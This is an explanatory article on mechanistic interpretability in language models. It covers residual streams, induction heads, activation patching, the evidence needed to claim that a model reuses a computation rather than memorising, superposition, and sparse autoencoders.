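# Features and circuits in language models: how to tell whether a model reuses a computation

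## Background: how a language model computes, and what features and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, step by step, what a trained neural network computes. Much of it concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text and predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions are good. Because no programmer writes the steps the model follows, researchers have to recover them from the trained network. They describe what they find in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the next word being a city. A circuit is a set of features or model parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a step or a whole task.

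A model that answers correctly in many contexts may use the same computation in all of them, or it may have learned a separate shortcut for each. This affects whether good test results carry over to untested inputs, because a collection of shortcuts can pass every test and still fail on a kind of question the tests didn't include.

### From text to a prediction

Almost all of today's leading language models are decoder-only transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this design part by part. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. How a word is split into tokens can depend on where it appears. A less common name such as "Ralph" may be a single token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it opens a paragraph.

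Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "Rome" a high score. The model starts by looking up each token of the prompt in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. At this stage, "in" has the same vector as it would in any other sentence, except that older models add information about its position. Newer models introduce that information later, inside the attention computation.

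From then on, each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; some authors write "feed-forward network"). Both blocks take the stream as input and add their output back in. If $x^l$ is the stream at the start of layer $l$, then

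$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Whatever one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers, unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

In the example, the vector at the last position begins with nothing in it about the Colosseum. Only attention can bring that information over, because MLP blocks work on each position separately. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these weights sum to one. It gets them by comparing a "query" vector, which it derives from the stream at $i$, with a "key" vector from the stream at each $j$. A close match gives a large weight, and researchers then say that the head attends from $i$ to $j$. The head's output at position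 $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where the matrix $W_{OV}$ fixes what the head picks up from each position and what it adds at the destination. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends and what it moves are separable matters, with separate matrices behind them, so a researcher can study one while holding the other fixed.

An MLP block consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries at one position and passes it through a simple non-linear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual interpretation, in which the input weights act as a pattern detector and the fixed vector is what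 the block contributes when the pattern is present. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model's software draws a token from them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the process again.

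Because every block adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Rome" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding (setting aside a rescaling step that most analyses treat as a constant). The sum shows how much each component, meaning a head or a whole MLP block, contributed directly, but not its indirect effects. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the "Rome" logit and still be indispensable, because a later MLP block depends on the head's output.

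Current models still have the additive stream with heads and MLPs around it, but they differ from this textbook picture in places. Many use MLP blocks with an extra gating step, and some replace each MLP block with a set of "expert" blocks. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* says the use of expert blocks has become popular again.

### Three claims about neural networks

The vocabulary of features and circuits took its present form in work on image networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

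1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: a set of features, plus the weighted edges that run between them in the original network.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

A "direction" here is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The feature's value on an input is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is the simplest case. In a language model, researchers also look for directions in the residual stream. The individual entries there have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

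The most fully worked example in *Zoom In* is a group of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. These neurons, in layer mixed3b, respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata and colleagues count ten of them in *Curve Detectors*. Each responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on their responses. The network learned to detect curves while being trained only to classify images.

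All of that describes a feature, because it states what the neurons detect. Much of the evidence comes from controlling or sampling the input. When Olah and colleagues optimised an image to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded, and the labels separated cleanly by strength of activation. It is less clear what the weak activations represent. Clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the neuron's activity, weighted by how strongly it fired, and Cammarata and colleagues suspect that labelling errors and noisy images account for much of the rest.

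The circuit is the account of how the network builds and uses the detector. The main inputs to each mixed3b curve detector are simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights in that grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when small curve segments line up along a larger arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it through negative weights. In the following layers, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve detectors as input. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and got curve neurons that approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

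So InceptionV1 detects curves once and several later detectors use the result, which is a very simple form of sharing. But the same network has separate, mirrored pathways for recognising dogs' heads facing left and right. These run side by side over three layers and inhibit each other before their outputs merge. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because a looser detector that ignored the arrangement of eyes and snout would have been easier to learn. They could not have told from the network's correct answers alone that it handles the two cases separately.

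Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks end up with similar parts. It is distinct from reuse, which means that the same parts do the same job in different contexts within one model. Either could hold without the other. The support for universality in 2020 was thin. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks and called their evidence anecdotal.

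Researchers found counterexamples to the first claim early on, at least to the simple version in which each neuron is a feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Polysemantic neurons are very common in language models, so researchers now usually break activations down into a large dictionary of sparse features before they look for circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) also partly automates the search for connections between features.

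### A circuit in a language model: the induction head

The standard example for language models comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied very small transformers without MLP blocks and worked out almost completely how they function. The smallest had no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

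One layer of attention adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A head attends from the present token to an earlier one and raises the score of a third as the next token. If "keep" appeared earlier in the text, the model raises the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". Because the head computes where to attend and what to add separately, it cannot tie the three tokens together, so it also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". The model amounts to a large look-up table with some systematic errors.

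With two layers, something else appears. Given text of the form "A B … A", the model predicts B. Consider "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where A is "cat" and B is "sat":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes down what it finds there. The stream at "sat" now includes the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In the second layer, at the final "cat", an induction head forms a query from the present token. The query matches keys at positions whose preceding token was "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat".
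3. The induction head copies the token it attends to: it adds a vector at the final position that raises the logit for "sat".

The induction head has to attend to the token after the earlier "cat", because the earlier "cat" itself is not useful to copy. This shift by one place depends on the previous-token head, which must finish before the induction head can use its output, so one-layer models lack induction heads. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

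Olah restates this in terms of features in an informal note in *Circuits Updates* (2025), published by Anthropic, the AI company where most of this work on language models took place. Let X be the feature for some token ("cat" in the example). The previous-token head turns X into another feature, prev(X), which means "the token before this one was X". The induction head matches X at the current position against prev(X) at earlier ones. The position it finds holds Y, the feature for a different token ("sat" in the example). The head converts Y into say(Y), a feature that pushes the model to output Y's token.

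On an ordinary sentence, a look-up table could produce the same prediction, because training text often describes cats sitting. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave their model random token sequences, each repeated three times. Statistics about which words go together could not help with these, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made this test part of the definition of an induction head, which must do its matching and copying on repeated random sequences, so the rule applies whatever tokens A and B are.

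This circuit completes patterns in the everyday sense, since it only continues a repetition. But it does so by following a general rule that works on sequences unlike anything in the training data. A model can therefore be "only completing a pattern" and also be applying a general procedure, so anyone who claims that a model reuses a computation has to state more exactly what that claim rules out.

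It is less certain how much of a large model's behaviour depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form in a short window early on, when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They suggest that induction heads account for most of this ability in models of every size, if the term includes looser heads that match similar tokens where no identical ones exist. They rate the evidence for "most" as strong and causal in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large ones.

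### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers get causal evidence by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the output. The simpler method is ablation, in which they remove a part's contribution and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to zero, while mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Mean ablation is slightly better motivated, because zero has no special meaning inside the model and may never occur in normal operation.

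Ablating part of a model can show that the part matters, but gives little indication of what it matters for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt carry many facts at once, including that the text is English, that it is stating the location of something, and that the something is the Colosseum. Ablating a part that handles any of these facts may make the model's answer worse.

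Activation patching narrows this down by using two prompts that differ in one respect. Let the clean prompt be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen place, such as the output of a single MLP block at a single position, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
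3. See how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".
4. Repeat for every place of interest.

Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so parts of the model that deal only with what the prompts share do the same thing in both runs, and swapping their activations changes nothing. Swapping has an effect only in parts that handle the difference between the landmarks. If the other prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would instead pick out the parts that track the language.

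To put a number on the result, researchers compare the patched run with the two unpatched ones. The formula in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, is

in slightly simpler notation,

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}}$$

where $R$ is the share of performance that the patch restores, and $s$ measures how well the model does, in each of the three runs, at giving the clean prompt's answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that $s$ is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", and that it comes to 4 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 2.6 after the patch. The patch has then restored 5.6 of a possible 7, or 80 per cent. The letter-counting study kept only prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differed by more than 0.5. With a smaller gap the denominator approaches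 zero and the percentage stops meaning much.

One can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas patching clean into corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words there raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the head's output alone does not bring back the completion, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head's output in the clean run does break the completion, so an experimenter who tried only restoring would miss the head.

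Redundancy causes the reverse problem. Some models have backup heads, which contribute little until another head is disabled and then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so an ablation there would make the original head look much less important than it normally is. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of score and the way of corrupting the prompt could also change the conclusion, in models of up to six billion parameters.

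Even a clear patching result applies only to prompts like those that produced it. If one head carries the landmark's identity in "The Colosseum is in", it may or may not do so in a French sentence, in a question about who built the Colosseum, or in a story that mentions it three paragraphs earlier.

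## Stating the claim so that evidence can decide it

Arguments about language models often contrast shallow, entangled features with reusable, algorithmic circuits. No experiment can decide between the two as stated, because each side combines several claims. Results are also hard to compare, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, because "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

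### Five questions in one contrast

The contrast joins at least five questions:

1. Does a single unit, such as one neuron, do the job, or do several connected parts do it together?
2. Do those parts do only this job, or are they entangled with unrelated ones?
3. Does the computation take few steps or many?
4. Does the model use it in one context or in many?
5. Does the model recall memorised answers, apply heuristics that are right in some cases, or follow an algorithm that gives the right answer across a stated range?

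Whether a computation is memorised or algorithmic does not determine how widely the model uses it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a lookup-table feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. It is active for "36+59=", and also when the model works out the year in a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. Conversely, a small transformer trained only to add hours on a clock could learn a procedure that is right for every pair of hours, but have no other task to use it for.

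Entanglement is also a poor guide to the other answers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most strongly tied to each attention head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two jobs. One of them both copies digits and predicts the encoded strings at the end of web addresses. An entangled head can still follow a fairly general rule. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as "second" after "first". The same head also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and promotes larger numbers.

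The number of steps in a computation is weak evidence of how general it is. An attention head that copies whatever token it attends to works for any token in one step, while a chain of two recalled facts takes two steps and fails whenever one of the facts is missing. The phrase "fractured entangled representation", which critics apply to badly organised networks, also covers two separate faults. One is computing the same thing in several unconnected places, and the other is letting unrelated things interfere with each other.

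### Rival explanations, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a model completes "36 + 59 =" with "95". Several explanations fit, and they differ in how far the model's success should extend beyond its training text:

1. The model memorised the string "36 + 59 = 95".
2. It relies on local word statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. "95" may simply be a common continuation of similar text.
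3. It has a lookup table. An entry such as "6 and 9 give 5" differs from a memorised string because the key is something the model represents about the input, and many different texts can produce the same key.
4. It combines heuristics, for instance one that favours answers between 80 and 100 and another that favours answers ending in 5. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several kinds that researchers have found.
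5. It follows a general procedure, such as adding column by column, or the trigonometric "Clock" method that Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose.

Each explanation, taken alone, predicts something different when the researcher changes the input or the model:

| Explanation | Unseen operands | Changed format | Removing the parts | Swapping an intermediate value |
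|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised string | Wrong, except by luck | Wrong once the text no longer matches | The model loses that item and little else | There is no intermediate value to swap |
| Local word statistics | A common-looking answer, right only by luck | The answer shifts with the wording | Similar wording suffers, whether or not it involves a sum | No consistent effect |
| Lookup table | Right if the table has the entries | Right if the model maps the new format onto the same keys | Errors on the missing entries only | Swapping the key gives the other entry's answer |
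| Collection of heuristics | Often close, with more errors where few rules apply | Some rules may still work and others not | Accuracy falls gradually, mostly where the lost rule applied | One aspect of the answer changes, such as its size or last digit |
| General procedure | Right across the stated range | Right if the model extracts the same quantities | Every input that needs the lost step fails | The answer becomes what the remaining steps give for the new value |

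The last column separates the explanations most clearly. Adding 36 and 59 by columns produces a carry of 1. If a researcher finds where the model represents the carry and sets it to 0, a model that adds by columns should answer 85 instead of 95. We would not expect that error from a model that recalls a memorised string.

Success on unseen operands may not show that a model computes sums, because the model could have stored a complete table. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, few enough for a large model to store. There are about $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so success on those does rule out a table of whole sums. A model that fails after a change of format may still have a sound procedure but be unable to convert the new format into inputs for it. The effects of removing a part are hard to interpret when the parts are entangled. *Interpreting Transformers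 Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating one entangled attention head can disrupt several unrelated functions at once.

A bigger problem is that one model can use several of these mechanisms at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a hierarchy running from memorised fragments and word statistics through heuristics to compact circuits, in which the lower levels persist alongside the higher ones. They therefore ask which mechanisms handle a given task, rather than where language models as a class belong in the hierarchy. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports tests that favour heuristics, but allows that exact computation may coexist with them in the same model. A model that had memorised common sums and computed the rest would still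 answer the common sums correctly after a researcher removed the procedure it used to compute the others.

One explanation can also be part of another. Column addition needs a table of one-digit sums, so finding a lookup entry doesn't show that the whole computation is a lookup. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests something similar about heuristics. A neuron that responds when the result leaves remainder 4 on division by 5 could be part of a circuit for the units digit, since such results always end in 4 or 9. The evidence for this is a small exploratory analysis, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. The claims "it uses a lookup table" and "it uses a general procedure" contradict each other only if they describe the same level of the computation.

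### Three grades of reuse

Claims of reuse also vary in strength. The weakest claim is that the same parts are active in both contexts (overlap). A stronger claim is that inserting the parts' activations from one context into the other produces the output expected from a shared computation (transfer). The strongest claim is that the parts take the same quantities as input in both contexts and do the same thing with them (functional identity).

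Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give evidence for all three in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. When Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?", it uses a set of 28 neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums. When the researchers patched activations from that question into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, which is 6 plus 8 (August is the eighth month). Since 14 isn't a month, the patch must have carried a sum that the model had not yet converted into a month, rather than just the finished answer, "February".

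Most claims of reuse rest on less than this, often on overlap alone. But two tasks may share a part only because it matters to every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, make this objection to earlier work that treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. They find that circuits described in terms of heads and MLP blocks overlap even between addition and science exam questions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a shared head may also produce a different output for each task it serves. By contrast, the paper found that two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73 per cent of the relevant heads on average, and that the outputs of those heads matched too.

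Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether heads behave the same way when the task changes. Their prompts stated which of the links A to B, B to C, and A to C were present. One instruction asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and the other asked whether A linked directly to C. They then slightly changed a head's output and measured the downstream response. In one small model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the instruction more than doubled an early head's effect on a later one, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale. The early head's effect on a third head between those two went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

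In another experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett prompted Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to read the first fact. They took a vector representing the difference between that instruction and one to read the second fact, and added it to the early activations. The same heads then responded more to the second fact, although the prompt had not changed.

Whether those heads perform the same function in both conditions depends on how one describes the function. They do not if it is "report whether A links to B", but they may well do if it is "report whichever fact the task calls for". Almost any two uses of a part will look alike if described vaguely enough, so a claim that the function is the same means little unless the researcher states the function beforehand, precisely enough that an experiment could contradict the claim.

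A successful transfer can also mislead. If the patch comes so late in the network that it moves a finished answer, the two contexts need not share any of the work that led to that answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler problem that can arise when researchers patch along a chosen direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. The patch may then act through a dormant direction, which is one that could change the output but along which the two prompts' activations do not differ.

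A small invented example shows how. Let an activation consist of two numbers, $(p, q)$. On a prompt about Rome it is $(1, 0)$, and on a prompt about Paris it is $(-1, 0)$. Later layers ignore $p$ but would answer "Rome" if $q$ were 1. Since $q$ is zero on both prompts, the model must be getting its answers from somewhere else. Now patch the Paris run along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, replacing its component along $v$ (which is $-1/\sqrt{2}$) with the one from the Rome run ($1/\sqrt{2}$):

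$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

Now $q$ is 1 and the model answers "Rome", as the researcher hoped, but through a pathway it used on neither prompt. Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the answer unchanged, so in this example it would expose the mistake.

### Hard cases

Two tasks may share only the components that produce an answer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the model Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how the counts shifted its output toward "yes" or "no". They identified eight attention heads that drove this effect. They then gave the model sixteen short reports in ordinary language and asked whether more of them supported one state than another. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy on this task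 by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers.

That is good evidence of overlap, and the heads clearly have some effect in both tasks. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might weigh evidence, or they might only help turn a result into one of those words. Changing the answer words in one task would help distinguish these possibilities. In the patching experiments on the language task, Li and colleagues took the replacement activations from other language prompts, not from the symbol strings. They therefore showed that the same heads matter in both tasks, but not that the heads' activations carry the same information.

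Li and Subramani found 17 components shared across six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, and these look even less like a shared algorithm. Fourteen are whole MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text. The model reuses these components, but that doesn't show that it answers science questions by adding.

Conversely, a model can store the same computation twice. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. They illustrate such questions with the birth year of Barack's wife, which requires one fact linking Barack to Michelle and another linking Michelle to 1964. After training far beyond the point where it fitted its training data, the model answered new combinations almost perfectly if the facts came from the set it had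 practised combining. It never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, even after 2 million training steps.

Wang and colleagues traced this to the model's use of different layers for the two lookups. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the upper layers need their own copy. Training did not favor storing a fact there unless it had served as the second step of some question. Both sets of layers recall facts, so in a sense they perform the same function, but they are different parts of the model. By the definition used here, this is duplication rather than reuse. The distinction matters because the model fails wherever the second copy is missing.

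Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tests for duplicates by editing a stored fact, confirming that the model gives the new answer to the direct question, and checking whether its answers to two-step questions change to match. In a standard transformer, they changed to match in 0 to 3 per cent of cases, depending on the training run. When Niu added a shared memory that the transformer read at several depths, the figure was 71 to 96 per cent.

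But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Niu also built transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and so share the computation by design. In these models, the two-step answers followed the edit in only 4 to 30 per cent of cases. Niu's explanation is that the models reuse the computation but have no separate place where an edit can write the new fact.

The induction head is a different kind of hard case, because the same circuit can be an algorithm or a heuristic depending on the task used to judge it. Its copying rule holds for any tokens in any text, so it is both algorithmic and reused. But it is an algorithm only for continuing a repetition, and when used to predict English it is a heuristic that sometimes works badly. For example, copying "love" after "All's fair in love and" would be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues describe other heads that suppress this sort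 of naive copying.

### Does "pattern completion" name a mechanism?

People who doubt claims about circuits often say that a language model only completes patterns, but this arguably describes what training rewards and leaves open how the model does it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact alone cannot explain why the first can name the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg.

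*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot model some capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) separates arguments that appeal to a model's training from arguments that appeal to its workings. Next-token prediction appears in both, as the training objective in one and as a description of the machine in the other, which may be why it is easy to confuse the two. According to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), if patterns may be of any level of abstraction, then essentially all the behaviour it studies counts as pattern matching, and the useful question is which kinds of pattern a model learns.

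The sceptic can answer that the training objective does affect how models behave. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on a simple cipher was 51 per cent when the message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same tendency in o1, an early model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason. These models are old, and we can infer little about current ones from the exact figures. The results do show that word statistics contribute to a task that has an exact procedure, but not that the models lack the procedure. Word statistics alone would hardly ever recover a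 whole improbable message, and GPT-4 recovered about one in eight.

Others defend pattern matching as a real mechanism, and not necessarily a poor one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both use it for everyday causal reasoning because it suits these problems, where abstracting from the details seldom helps.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives pattern matching an exact definition. Suppose that in an invented task "red square 7" and "blue circle 7" have the same answer, that "red square 4" and "blue circle 4" do too, and that no training example shows the two phrases leading to different answers. A learner then has evidence from two shared contexts that "red square" and "blue circle" are interchangeable. If the training data also includes the answer to "red square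 9", the learner can answer "blue circle 9" by substitution. The coverage of the data is every input that a chain of such substitutions can reach from the training examples, and the paper defines pattern matching as generalisation within that coverage.

This makes pattern matching a hypothesis that evidence can refute. When Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on random two-step mappings over 50 tokens, its accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training lasted. Accuracy on inputs inside the coverage rose with the number of shared contexts. They randomised the mappings so that substitution would be the main way to generalise. Real language offers other ways, and they name two of them, which are using general properties of a function, such as the order of its operands not mattering, and applying the same operation at different positions.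 So on their account, reusing a computation is an alternative to pattern matching.

Their definition is for inputs of fixed length, but we can extend it informally to the induction head. Suppose a token is never part of a repetition in the training data. No chain of substitutions leads from the training examples to a text that repeats this token, because none of the examples has it as the copied answer. If an induction head still copies the token correctly, it has generalised beyond the coverage, and by this definition that is not pattern matching.

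## Finding features and checking that the model uses them

Most tests of the rival explanations require a researcher to find some quantity inside the model. For example, to change a carry from 1 to 0, the researcher must first know where the model represents the carry. The researcher is unlikely to find a single neuron that is active exactly when there is a carry, because neurons in language models rarely correspond to one property. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

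### Superposition in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to store three features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case where each feature gets a direction of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

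If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer's activation is $h = x_1w_1+x_2w_2+x_3w_3$. A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so an active feature also causes false readings of −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU, which is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these errors as long as only one feature is active:

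| Active features (strength 1) | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1, because the other subtracts 0.5. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the layer has the same activation as when none are active, so no method of reading the layer could distinguish the two cases.

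Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features occur together. If three features are each active independently on 1 input in 100, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active on half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks store more features when those features occur less often. The networks had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five in a pentagon. Layers in real language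 models have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Both neurons in the 120-degree example are polysemantic. The second neuron's activation is about 0.87 when feature 2 is active and −0.87 when feature 3 is, so it carries information about both. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read from the weights. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections, and Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider these individually.

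### Sparse autoencoders

To undo superposition, researchers have to recover the feature directions without knowing what they are or how many exist. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

Here $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ are learned, $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and each entry of $z$ states how strongly that direction is present. Researchers often call these entries latents, to leave open whether they match the features the model itself represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which for non-negative latents is

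$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\right]$$

The average runs over activations recorded while the model processes ordinary text. The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimising it alone could give a dictionary that uses thousands of latents at once, none of them with a clear meaning. The second term adds up the latents' activations, so the loss is lower when fewer of them are active. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Designers usually fix the columns of $D$ at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the latents smaller and the columns longer.

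The sparsity term makes latents understate the strength of features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for it. Setting the latent to $z$ gives a loss of $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and penalize the number of active latents.

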